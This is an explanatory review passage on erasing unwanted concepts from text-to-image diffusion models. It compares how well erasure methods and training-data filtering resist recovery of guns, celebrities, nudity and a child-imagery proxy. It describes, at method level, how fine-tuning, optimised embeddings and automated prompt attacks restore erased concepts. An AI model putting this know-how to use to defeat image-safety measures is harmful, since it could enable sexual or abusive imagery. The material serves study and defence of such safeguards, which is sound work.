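*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that further training can bring back erased concepts. It tested MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, on ten celebrities. After only 20 steps of further training on 250 images, the celebrities reappeared at a rate of 12%. With 50 images and 1,000 steps, the rate was 16%. In another test, a model with cars erased drew a car after further training when asked for a photo of an airplane.

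Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared more methods in *Erased but Recoverable*. They erased guns from each model, then used three common ways of personalising a generator to teach it to draw a particular dog from four pictures. The table gives the recovery rate for guns.

| Erasure method | Before training | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
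| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Co-Erasing uses example images as well as text to define the target. ResAlign and SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, are designed to withstand later training. Almost all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test cases, so a rise from 8% to 10% may be a single image. ESD's rise after DreamBooth is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. After the training, one automated prompt search also succeeded more often against ESD (up from 20% to 51%), although another succeeded less often (down from 47% to 24%).

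The return rate is a poor measure of how much knowledge an edit has left behind. UCE did badly when Lu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues tested it with optimised embeddings, yet training on dog pictures barely affected it. Guns erased with ESD came back far more often after such training. The rate seems to depend mostly on how easily new training disturbs the block.

Some of the parallel heads in an attention layer hardly change during further training. Li and colleagues argue that an erasure is fragile if it relies on altering these heads, because later training tends to restore their original behaviour. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during the erasure. After DreamBooth training, the gun rate rose from 0% to 34% with no heads frozen, but only to 6% with those 30 frozen.

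Their own comparison weakens this explanation. Freezing 30 random heads gave a rate of 4% after the training, and so did freezing the 30 least stable. Freezing the stable heads did work better against the first prompt search, with a final rate of 16%, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable. But most of that gap existed before the models were trained on dogs. Freezing some heads clearly helped, but the evidence that the choice of heads matters is much weaker.

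In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that concepts erased with UCE and ESD came back after a little training on those same concepts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method of this kind, including theirs, can guarantee protection against such training. Recovery after this training is weaker evidence of residual knowledge, because the model could be learning the concept from scratch from the new pictures. The evidence would be more convincing if the edited model learned the concept much faster than a similar model that had never known it.

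### Spread-out storage or a cut route?

All these recoveries could occur either because concepts are spread across the model and the edits missed some of the parts, or because each concept sits in one small place and the edit only cut the route from the words to it.

UCE shows why the results are hard to interpret. Some embedding can nearly always undo its edit, so we would expect an optimised embedding to bring churches back whether the denoiser drew them with 50 weights or 50 million. The words "red bird" and "bicycle" could also be ways to activate a concept stored in a few weights, and chosen starting noise could activate it without any words. Training on dog pictures could restore access to those weights as easily as it could strengthen surviving copies of the concept.

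An optimised embedding recovered the object in 65.9% of images after ESD-x, the version of ESD that trains only cross-attention, but in 31.8% after ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. Accuracy on other objects was almost the same for both. This suggests that ESD-x mostly breaks the link between the prompt and the object, while ESD-u comes closer to removing the model's ability to generate it. The comparison doesn't show how many of the weights that ESD-u changed were important.

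STEREO's results suggest that an erased object can be recovered in more than one way. Text prompts rarely recovered it, but starting from a partly generated image still did so fairly often. Both methods could rely on the same small set of weights, though, so these results don't settle whether the knowledge is spread across the model either. The success of gradient ascent doesn't settle it, because that method changes weights throughout the U-Net regardless of where the concept is stored. Its training objective also does nothing to protect other objects, so it would probably damage them even if churches occupied a few weights of their own.

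Permanently switching off parts of a model can show that a concept isn't stored in those parts, but it can't rule out compact storage elsewhere. For example, the weights that CAD zeroed might have been only part of a route to a compact store further on. Repeated pruning of memorised images came closer to an answer, but it covered only one type of layer and targeted single photographs.

A more decisive experiment would recover the same object from one edited model in three ways, using an embedding, a half-made picture and harmless training. Researchers would then switch off small sets of weights throughout the denoiser. If switching off one set stopped every kind of recovery and left other objects intact, that would be strong evidence for compact storage. If the object kept returning whichever small set they switched off, distributed storage would be the better explanation. Xiang and colleagues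 have taken a step in this direction by showing that their recovered pictures activate internal representations specific to the concept. Researchers could next remove those representations and see whether the other recovery methods still work.

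## Trials of wider edits and filtered training data

If many inputs lead to a harmful concept and many weights help produce it, an edit that covers more inputs or weights should be harder to undo. It should also damage more harmless pictures, because those depend on some of the same weights. If the concept depends on only a few inputs and weights, a small edit in the right place should work about as well as a large one and damage few harmless pictures. Trials of wider remedies can only roughly test these predictions, because a wider edit usually differs from a narrow one in other ways too, such as how long the training lasts and what the edited model learns to draw instead.

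### Training against attempts at recovery

An ordinary fine-tuning method erases the concept's name and leaves related inputs to chance. Adversarial training also searches for inputs that still work, and erases those. RECE does this with a formula, while AdvUnlearn, a method from 2024, does it by gradient training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe the search as minimising

E ‖ε_new(z_t, c*) − ε_old(z_t, c)‖²

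where c is the concept's name and c* is the adversarial input. A low value means that the edited model responds to c* much as the original responded to the name. AdvUnlearn then trains the model to treat c* as harmless, while a second term in the objective holds its responses to unrelated prompts steady. STEREO separates the two stages. According to Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, it first collects strong adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model once against them.

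Li and colleagues argue that finding more inputs is not enough, because the training target is also badly chosen. They used ESD to erase the word "nudity" and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for that word and four related ones. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and its closest synonym, but much less for three more loosely related terms. Editing one phrase should produce this pattern if it changes the predictions for other inputs only to the extent that they overlap with that phrase.

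Their method, AEGIS, therefore learns a new embedding, c′, to define what the model should move away from. It chooses c′ so that the original model responds to it in nearly the same way as to the concept's name, while keeping that response close to the edited model's current response to the name. Li and colleagues conjecture that c′ ends up near the centre of the cluster of related meanings. AEGIS then uses ESD's training formula with c′ in place of the name.

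The new target helped much more than the adversarial inputs did. After plain ESD, an automated prompt search (UnlearnDiffAtk) brought nudity back in 76% of cases. AdvUnlearn reduced this to 65%. With the new target, the rate fell to 26% for ESD and 6% for AdvUnlearn.

When a training step would move the weights further from their original values, AEGIS also removes some of that outward movement to limit damage. This doesn't require a list of harmless concepts to protect, so it can't favour listed concepts over omitted ones. The table shows how often three kinds of crafted prompt recovered nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with every method applied to the U-Net. SalUn is a fine-tuning method that changes only the weights with the most influence on the concept.

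| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 83% | 16.7 |
| UCE | 94% | 80% | 33% | 17.1 |
| ESD | 88% | 73% | 70% | 18.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80% | 65% | 60% | 19.3 |
| STEREO | 46% | 14% | 7% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 20% | 11% | 7% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 4% | 17.4 |

SalUn doubled the FID, which fits the prediction that thorough removal harms image quality. AEGIS doesn't fit it, because it was the hardest model to attack and its FID rose by less than one point. However, FID can miss damage to particular concepts. STEREO's FID suggests little damage here, but in Lu and colleagues' probes, a model edited with STEREO generated recognisable images of other objects only about half the time. AEGIS might have similar damage that FID doesn't capture.

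The choice of network may matter as well. Zheng and colleagues report that a version of AdvUnlearn that trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net produced nudity on only 2.0% of P4D prompts and 3.5% of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. But its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.0 to 28.9. The two papers used different tests, so the gap between 80% and 2% on P4D may be due as much to the prompts as to the network.

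### Erasing a concept together with its surroundings

Another way to cover more inputs is to train on many ordinary sentences that contain the erased name, but this can easily remove other concepts too. If a developer trains a model to respond to "a church beside a lake" as if the prompt were just "a building", the model learns to drop the lake as well as the church.

Pham and colleagues avoid this by putting the same context on both sides. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, would train the model to treat "a church beside a lake" as the original treats "a building beside a lake". If c is the context, e the erased concept and a its replacement, the training minimises

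E ‖ε_new(z_t, c + e) − ε_old(z_t, c + a)‖²

The two prompts differ only in the concept, so training focuses on that difference. A language model writes the contexts, and 20 sets of prompts per concept are enough for most of the experiments.

The researchers compared paired contexts with one-sided ones by erasing five objects. They added the contexts to ESD, AdvUnlearn and AP, a method that searches for harmless concepts to protect. The table's results are based only on an image classifier's top prediction.

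| Method | Erased objects not recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89% | 47% |
| ESD, one-sided contexts | 99% | 35% |
| ESD, paired contexts | 95% | 73% |
| AP | 92% | 61% |
| AP, one-sided contexts | 98% | 45% |
| AP, paired contexts | 94% | 74% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 46% |
| AdvUnlearn, paired contexts | 99% | 73% |

As predicted, one-sided contexts erased more and did more damage. Paired contexts cover just as many sentences, yet they improved both erasure and results on other objects for ESD and AP. With AdvUnlearn, they lowered erasure by one point and raised the score on other objects by 27 points. Much of the damage from wide coverage therefore came from an ambiguous training signal, which trained the model to forget the surroundings too.

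Pairing makes the erasure somewhat less thorough. With ESD, one-sided contexts kept the erased object out of the classifier's top five guesses in 96% of images, while paired contexts did so in only 82%. Traces of the object seem to survive more often when the training protects everything around it.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether adding extra random noise during generation, the simplest of Lu and colleagues' probes, brought back erased celebrities. An AI model rated each image's resemblance to the erased person from 0 to 100. With paired contexts, the average fell from 39.63 to 14.94 for AP and from about 28 to 12 for ESD, but only from 33 to 30 for another method, AGE. Pham and colleagues hypothesise that their training destroys concepts instead of steering around them. The drop for AP is encouraging, but a score of 15 still indicates some resemblance. Nudity was harder to remove,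 and Ring-A-Bell prompts brought it back in about 40% of cases after AP with paired contexts, compared with about half without them.

Closed-form edits benefited less from wider coverage. Pham and colleagues found that adding whole contexts to such an edit made the model forget too much, so for UCE they mixed a small amount of related phrases, such as "a man", into the vectors for a celebrity's name. When these phrases made up 0.1% of the mixture, the resemblance score for ten erased celebrities fell from 4.5 to 2.8, but the score for people the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 31 to 24. At 20%, the scores were 2.5 and 10. In this case wider coverage improved erasure very little and did a lot of damage to the people the model was supposed to keep, as the algebra of these edits would suggest.

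### Several prototypes for one broad concept

Violence is harder to define visually than a celebrity, because violent scenes such as a riot and a gunfight look quite different. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that earlier methods fail on such broad concepts because they represent each one by a single signal. Their method instead uses several prototypes, each representing one common form of the concept.

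1. It generates images from 400 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair are the same except that only one of them includes the concept.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors, and the method subtracts the vectors for images without the concept from the vectors for images with it.
3. It groups the differences into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype.
4. For each prototype, it learns a text embedding whose end-of-text vector points in the same direction, so that the denoiser can use it.

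When a user enters a prompt, the program finds the closest prototype, p. If the match is close enough, it adds a term to classifier-free guidance that steers away from p:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)] − β · [ε_θ(z_t, p) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

This works like a negative prompt that adapts to each request. If no prototype is close enough, the model generates the picture as usual, which should limit side effects on harmless prompts.

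Across I2P's seven categories, an automatic detector flagged 35.6% of images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5.2% of those made with prototypes. For violent prompts, prototypes reduced the share from 40.1% to 5.8%. The share was 14.2% with RECE and 9.6% with SAFREE. These results give moderate support to the view that one phrase or direction covers only part of a broad concept, because TRCE, which edits the weights, did nearly as well without prototypes of this kind, with 6.2% flagged on violence and 5.7% overall.

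The method also reveals little about how the model stores the concept of violence. It leaves every weight unchanged, and a user who downloads the model can simply delete the extra term.

### One block of the text encoder

The best recent case for a localised edit is HiRM, a method Lee and colleagues published in February 2026. It changes only the first of the 12 blocks in CLIP's text encoder. Basu and colleagues had traced visual attributes to that block and edited one matrix in it with DIFF-QUICKFIX.

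HiRM differs in where it measures success. It trains the weights of the first block, but judges them by the encoder's final output. For a prompt that contains the erased concept, it pushes the final vector at each token position, h_t, towards a chosen vector r_t:

(1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − r_t‖²

One version (HiRM-R) uses random directions for r_t. The other (HiRM-S) uses the vectors of a harmless replacement, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so HiRM-S instead takes the vectors of a sexual prompt and subtracts an estimate of what nudity contributes to them.

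The distinction matters because the early layers hold features that many concepts share. When Lee and colleagues based the training on the first block's own output, nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.8% of images from a set of I2P prompts, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 31.0 to 18.7. Basing the training of the same weights on the final output avoided most of that damage. The small set of weights that controls nudity evidently also affects many harmless prompts, so a maker must choose carefully how to change those weights to avoid damaging other images.

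HiRM-S also removed 96% of the target objects in UnlearnCanvas and kept 98% of the others. UCE removed 94% of the targets but kept only 39% of the others.

### Wider edits to the denoiser

Two methods from November 2026 make wider changes to the denoiser. The first, *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses a closed-form edit of the keys and values in the cross-attention layers to remove nudity and violence together. To protect harmless pictures, it splits the embedding space into perpendicular directions, measures how much the text vectors of ordinary captions vary along each one, and edits only along directions where this variation is below a threshold. If the variation along three directions is 9, 0.5 and 0.01, a threshold of 0.1 allows edits along one of them and a threshold of 1 allows edits along two.

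HOSE sets a strict threshold for the shallow layers of the U-Net, which handle textures and edges, and a looser one for the deep layers. Wei and colleagues also tried the same threshold in every layer, a comparison that isolates the drawbacks of wider coverage unusually well.

| Threshold | Nudity detections on I2P | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 560 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Strict in every layer | 178 | 26.2 | 31.3 |
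| Different for shallow, middle and deep layers | 116 | 26.1 | 34.9 |
| Loose in every layer | 54 | 25.3 | 40.3 |

Letting the edits use more text directions removed more nudity but made ordinary pictures worse, as predicted. This trade-off shows that nudity overlaps with ordinary captions in the text embedding. It doesn't show how many layers encode nudity, because all three edits change the same matrices and differ only in how many text directions they may use.

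The varied thresholds did only modestly better than the midpoint between the strict and loose settings. HOSE left 116 detections, exactly at the midpoint, and its FID was 34.9, less than a point below the midpoint of 35.8. In the same comparison, RECE removed slightly more nudity, leaving 98 detections, but its FID was worse, at 40.4.

HOSE was less effective at removing violence than nudity. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, it cut nudity detections from 231 to 19, the lowest count of any method compared. For violence, a detector still flagged 20% of images, down from 44%, compared with 11% for RECE. Wei and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts such as violence lack fixed visual cues and spread over several regions of the embedding space, and that parts of the model other than cross-attention can rebuild them. This is plausible, but at least some of the shortfall comes from HOSE itself, because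 RECE also edits only cross-attention and did better.

Zheng and colleagues' method, OPSD-Erase, trains small adapters on the attention layers. It changes the query and output matrices as well as the keys and values. In each round, the edited model generates a picture from a prompt for the unwanted concept, c₁. At every latent x_t it passes through, training compares its next step with the step that the original model would take from the same latent for a safe prompt, c₂:

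½ ‖μ_new(x_t, c₁) − μ_old(x_t, c₂)‖²

Here μ is the latent after one more step. Harmless prompts go through the same process with c₁ and c₂ identical, which preserves the model's behaviour on them. Because the latents come from the edited model's own attempts, the training corrects errors where they occur.

To check that this matters, Zheng and colleagues followed four edited models step by step and measured how far each strayed from the safe step. UCE and an adapter method, SPM, strayed substantially throughout. Concept Ablation, which trains on a fixed collection of images from the original model, strayed further as its latents moved away from those in the collection. OPSD-Erase stayed close to the safe step, but it trains on this same measure, so its low score isn't independent evidence. The other three results suggest that some erasures fail because of how researchers train them.

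OPSD-Erase did little harm to the models' general performance. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID went from 27.18 to 27.23 when it removed sexual content. On Z-Image, the score for following prompts fell from 61.2 to 59.1. Removing all seven I2P categories at once lowered that score further, to 55.2. Removing ten everyday objects together left it at 60.1, and none of the ten appeared in the test images. The breadth of the concepts removed thus seems to affect prompt-following more than their number does, which fits the idea that broad harmful concepts overlap more with harmless ones.

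### Does the localised edit hold its own?

The table compares the three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the HiRM-S version.

| Method | What it changes | Nudity on I2P | Nudity on Ring-A-Bell | CLIP score, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM-S | First block of the text encoder | 17.8% → 0.7% of images | 95.8% → 1.1% of images | 31.5 → 30.6 |
| HOSE | Keys and values in cross-attention | 560 → 116 detections | 231 → 19 detections | 26.4 → 26.1 |
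| OPSD-Erase | Adapters on attention layers | 34.7% → 0.5% of images | 59.5% → 0% of images | 31.0 → 30.8 |

The different starting points show that the three teams ran different tests, but all three papers include UCE, so it can serve as a baseline. UCE cut nudity on I2P by 72% in Wei and colleagues' test, 76% in Zheng and colleagues' and 95% in Lee and colleagues'. HiRM's 96% therefore came on an easier test and was barely better than UCE's result in the same test. HOSE's 79% was also only a little better than UCE's result, while OPSD-Erase's 98% was far better. HiRM's advantage is clearer on crafted prompts, where UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 19% of cases after HiRM-S, 35% after UCE and 54% after DIFF-QUICKFIX.

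On this older model, an edit to one block resists typed prompts fairly well, though the best wider edit looks stronger. The one-block edit was less successful on Flux. Lee and colleagues put the edited CLIP encoder into Flux without further training, and Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity in 38% to 44% of cases, down from about 88%. Concept Ablation, fine-tuned on Flux's denoiser, reduced the rate to between 6% and 12%. Flux also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM does not edit, so the harmful meaning can still reach the denoiser.

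Combining edits to both networks worked better than either alone. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 24% to 29% of the time against EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux's denoiser. Adding HiRM's encoder cut this to between 1% and 3%, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed at 30.5. This supports the prediction that covering more of the system gives more protection, but the expected harm to other images didn't appear. It did appear when Lee and colleagues joined HiRM's encoder to a U-Net from which another method had erased 50 celebrities. Recognition of the celebrities it was meant to keep fell from 88% to 79%.

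These results do not establish where the model stores its knowledge of a concept. HiRM, like DIFF-QUICKFIX, leaves the denoiser unchanged. OPSD-Erase changes the denoiser, but it trains the model to treat one prompt as another, and its objective does not directly reduce the model's ability to draw the concept in response to other inputs. Zheng and colleagues tested it only with fixed sets of text prompts, and they acknowledge that image inputs, editing tools and other interfaces might recover what the prompts did not. By comparison, the fine-tuning that resisted learned embeddings of memorised images changed all the model's weights.

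### Removing the pictures before training

Filtering the training data is the broadest remedy, because the denoiser never learns from the removed images. It also tests whether a model can assemble a concept from harmless parts. Child-safety organisations recommend removing images of children from training sets that include adult sexual content, because a model might combine the two even if all illegal images have been removed. Creţu and colleagues evaluated this measure in December 2025, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content.

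The first difficulty in filtering the training data was finding the images of children. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic detectors, which used the images, the captions or both. The best detector found 94% of the images of children, but it also flagged 35% of the images without children. In a collection of billions, the 6% it missed would come to millions of images.

The researchers then trained denoisers with Stable Diffusion's design from scratch, on two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million images. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise as similar as possible. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset, but an estimated 9,800 images of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger. Human raters judged whether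 the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made the target only a little harder to produce. With the model trained on the smaller dataset, it took at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which works out to a success rate of about 22% per attempt. With the model trained on the larger dataset, it took at most 9, or about 28% per attempt. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to give even less protection with commercial datasets, because more images would get past the filter and the models would generalise better.

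Raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be, on average, seven to eight years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. The filtered models seem to have generated the most similar subject they had learned well.

Even this protection nearly vanished when the researchers trained the filtered models a little further on ordinary pictures of children. The model trained on the smaller dataset then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on the larger dataset needed no extra attempts. Part of the age difference remained, about three years.

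Unlike the return of an erased concept, this recovery isn't evidence that the concept was stored in many places, because the model learned about children from new pictures after the filter had kept that knowledge out. It shows that the protection from broadly filtering the training data doesn't last if a later user can supply what was removed.

### Building the whole from its parts

The glasses experiment offers some evidence of recombination, but the filtered model could instead have learned to generate children wearing glasses directly from its training data. The filter left thousands of images of children in that data, and some of those children may have worn glasses.

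Creţu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with Sprigatito, a green cat-like Pokémon that didn't exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. For this concept, the model behaves like one trained on perfectly filtered data. It never produced the character, either from the name or from 20 written descriptions with five attempts each. The model had surely seen cats, leaves and cartoons, but it didn't combine them into this design, so there is a limit to what a model can build from parts it has learned.

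After further training on 200 pictures of the character, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. Probably few or none of those pictures showed it in glasses, so the model must have combined the new character with a concept it had already learned. When the researchers replaced the character's name with scrambled letters and trained only the U-Net, the model learned the character but couldn't reliably add the glasses. Training the text encoder as well raised the success rate to 85 of 100. Combining concepts therefore depends partly on how the encoder represents their names.

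Whether a model can rebuild a missing concept seems to depend on how specific the concept is. A character with one exact appearance is hard to produce from a description, but a broad concept that combines two familiar things is much easier because many different pictures count as success. Harmful concepts are often combinations like this, and a filter can prevent them only by removing one of the ingredients almost completely from the training data.

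Filtering training data can work against people who only type prompts, but it has serious drawbacks. OpenAI's researchers trained GLIDE without pictures of people and couldn't get it to draw any. The filter for Stable Diffusion 2 removed only explicit images, and later studies still got explicit pictures from those models. Filtering out pictures of children falls between these two approaches and had its own side effects. Pictures of mothers showed older women than before, and one filtered model was more likely than its unfiltered counterpart to draw women in a stylised way, for example as paintings.

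Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives limited protection to models a company runs on its own servers, and none to models people can download. They tested filtering alone, but a company could combine it with prompt filters and limits on use. The Sprigatito test indicates that even a perfect filter would not stop someone who trains a downloaded model further.
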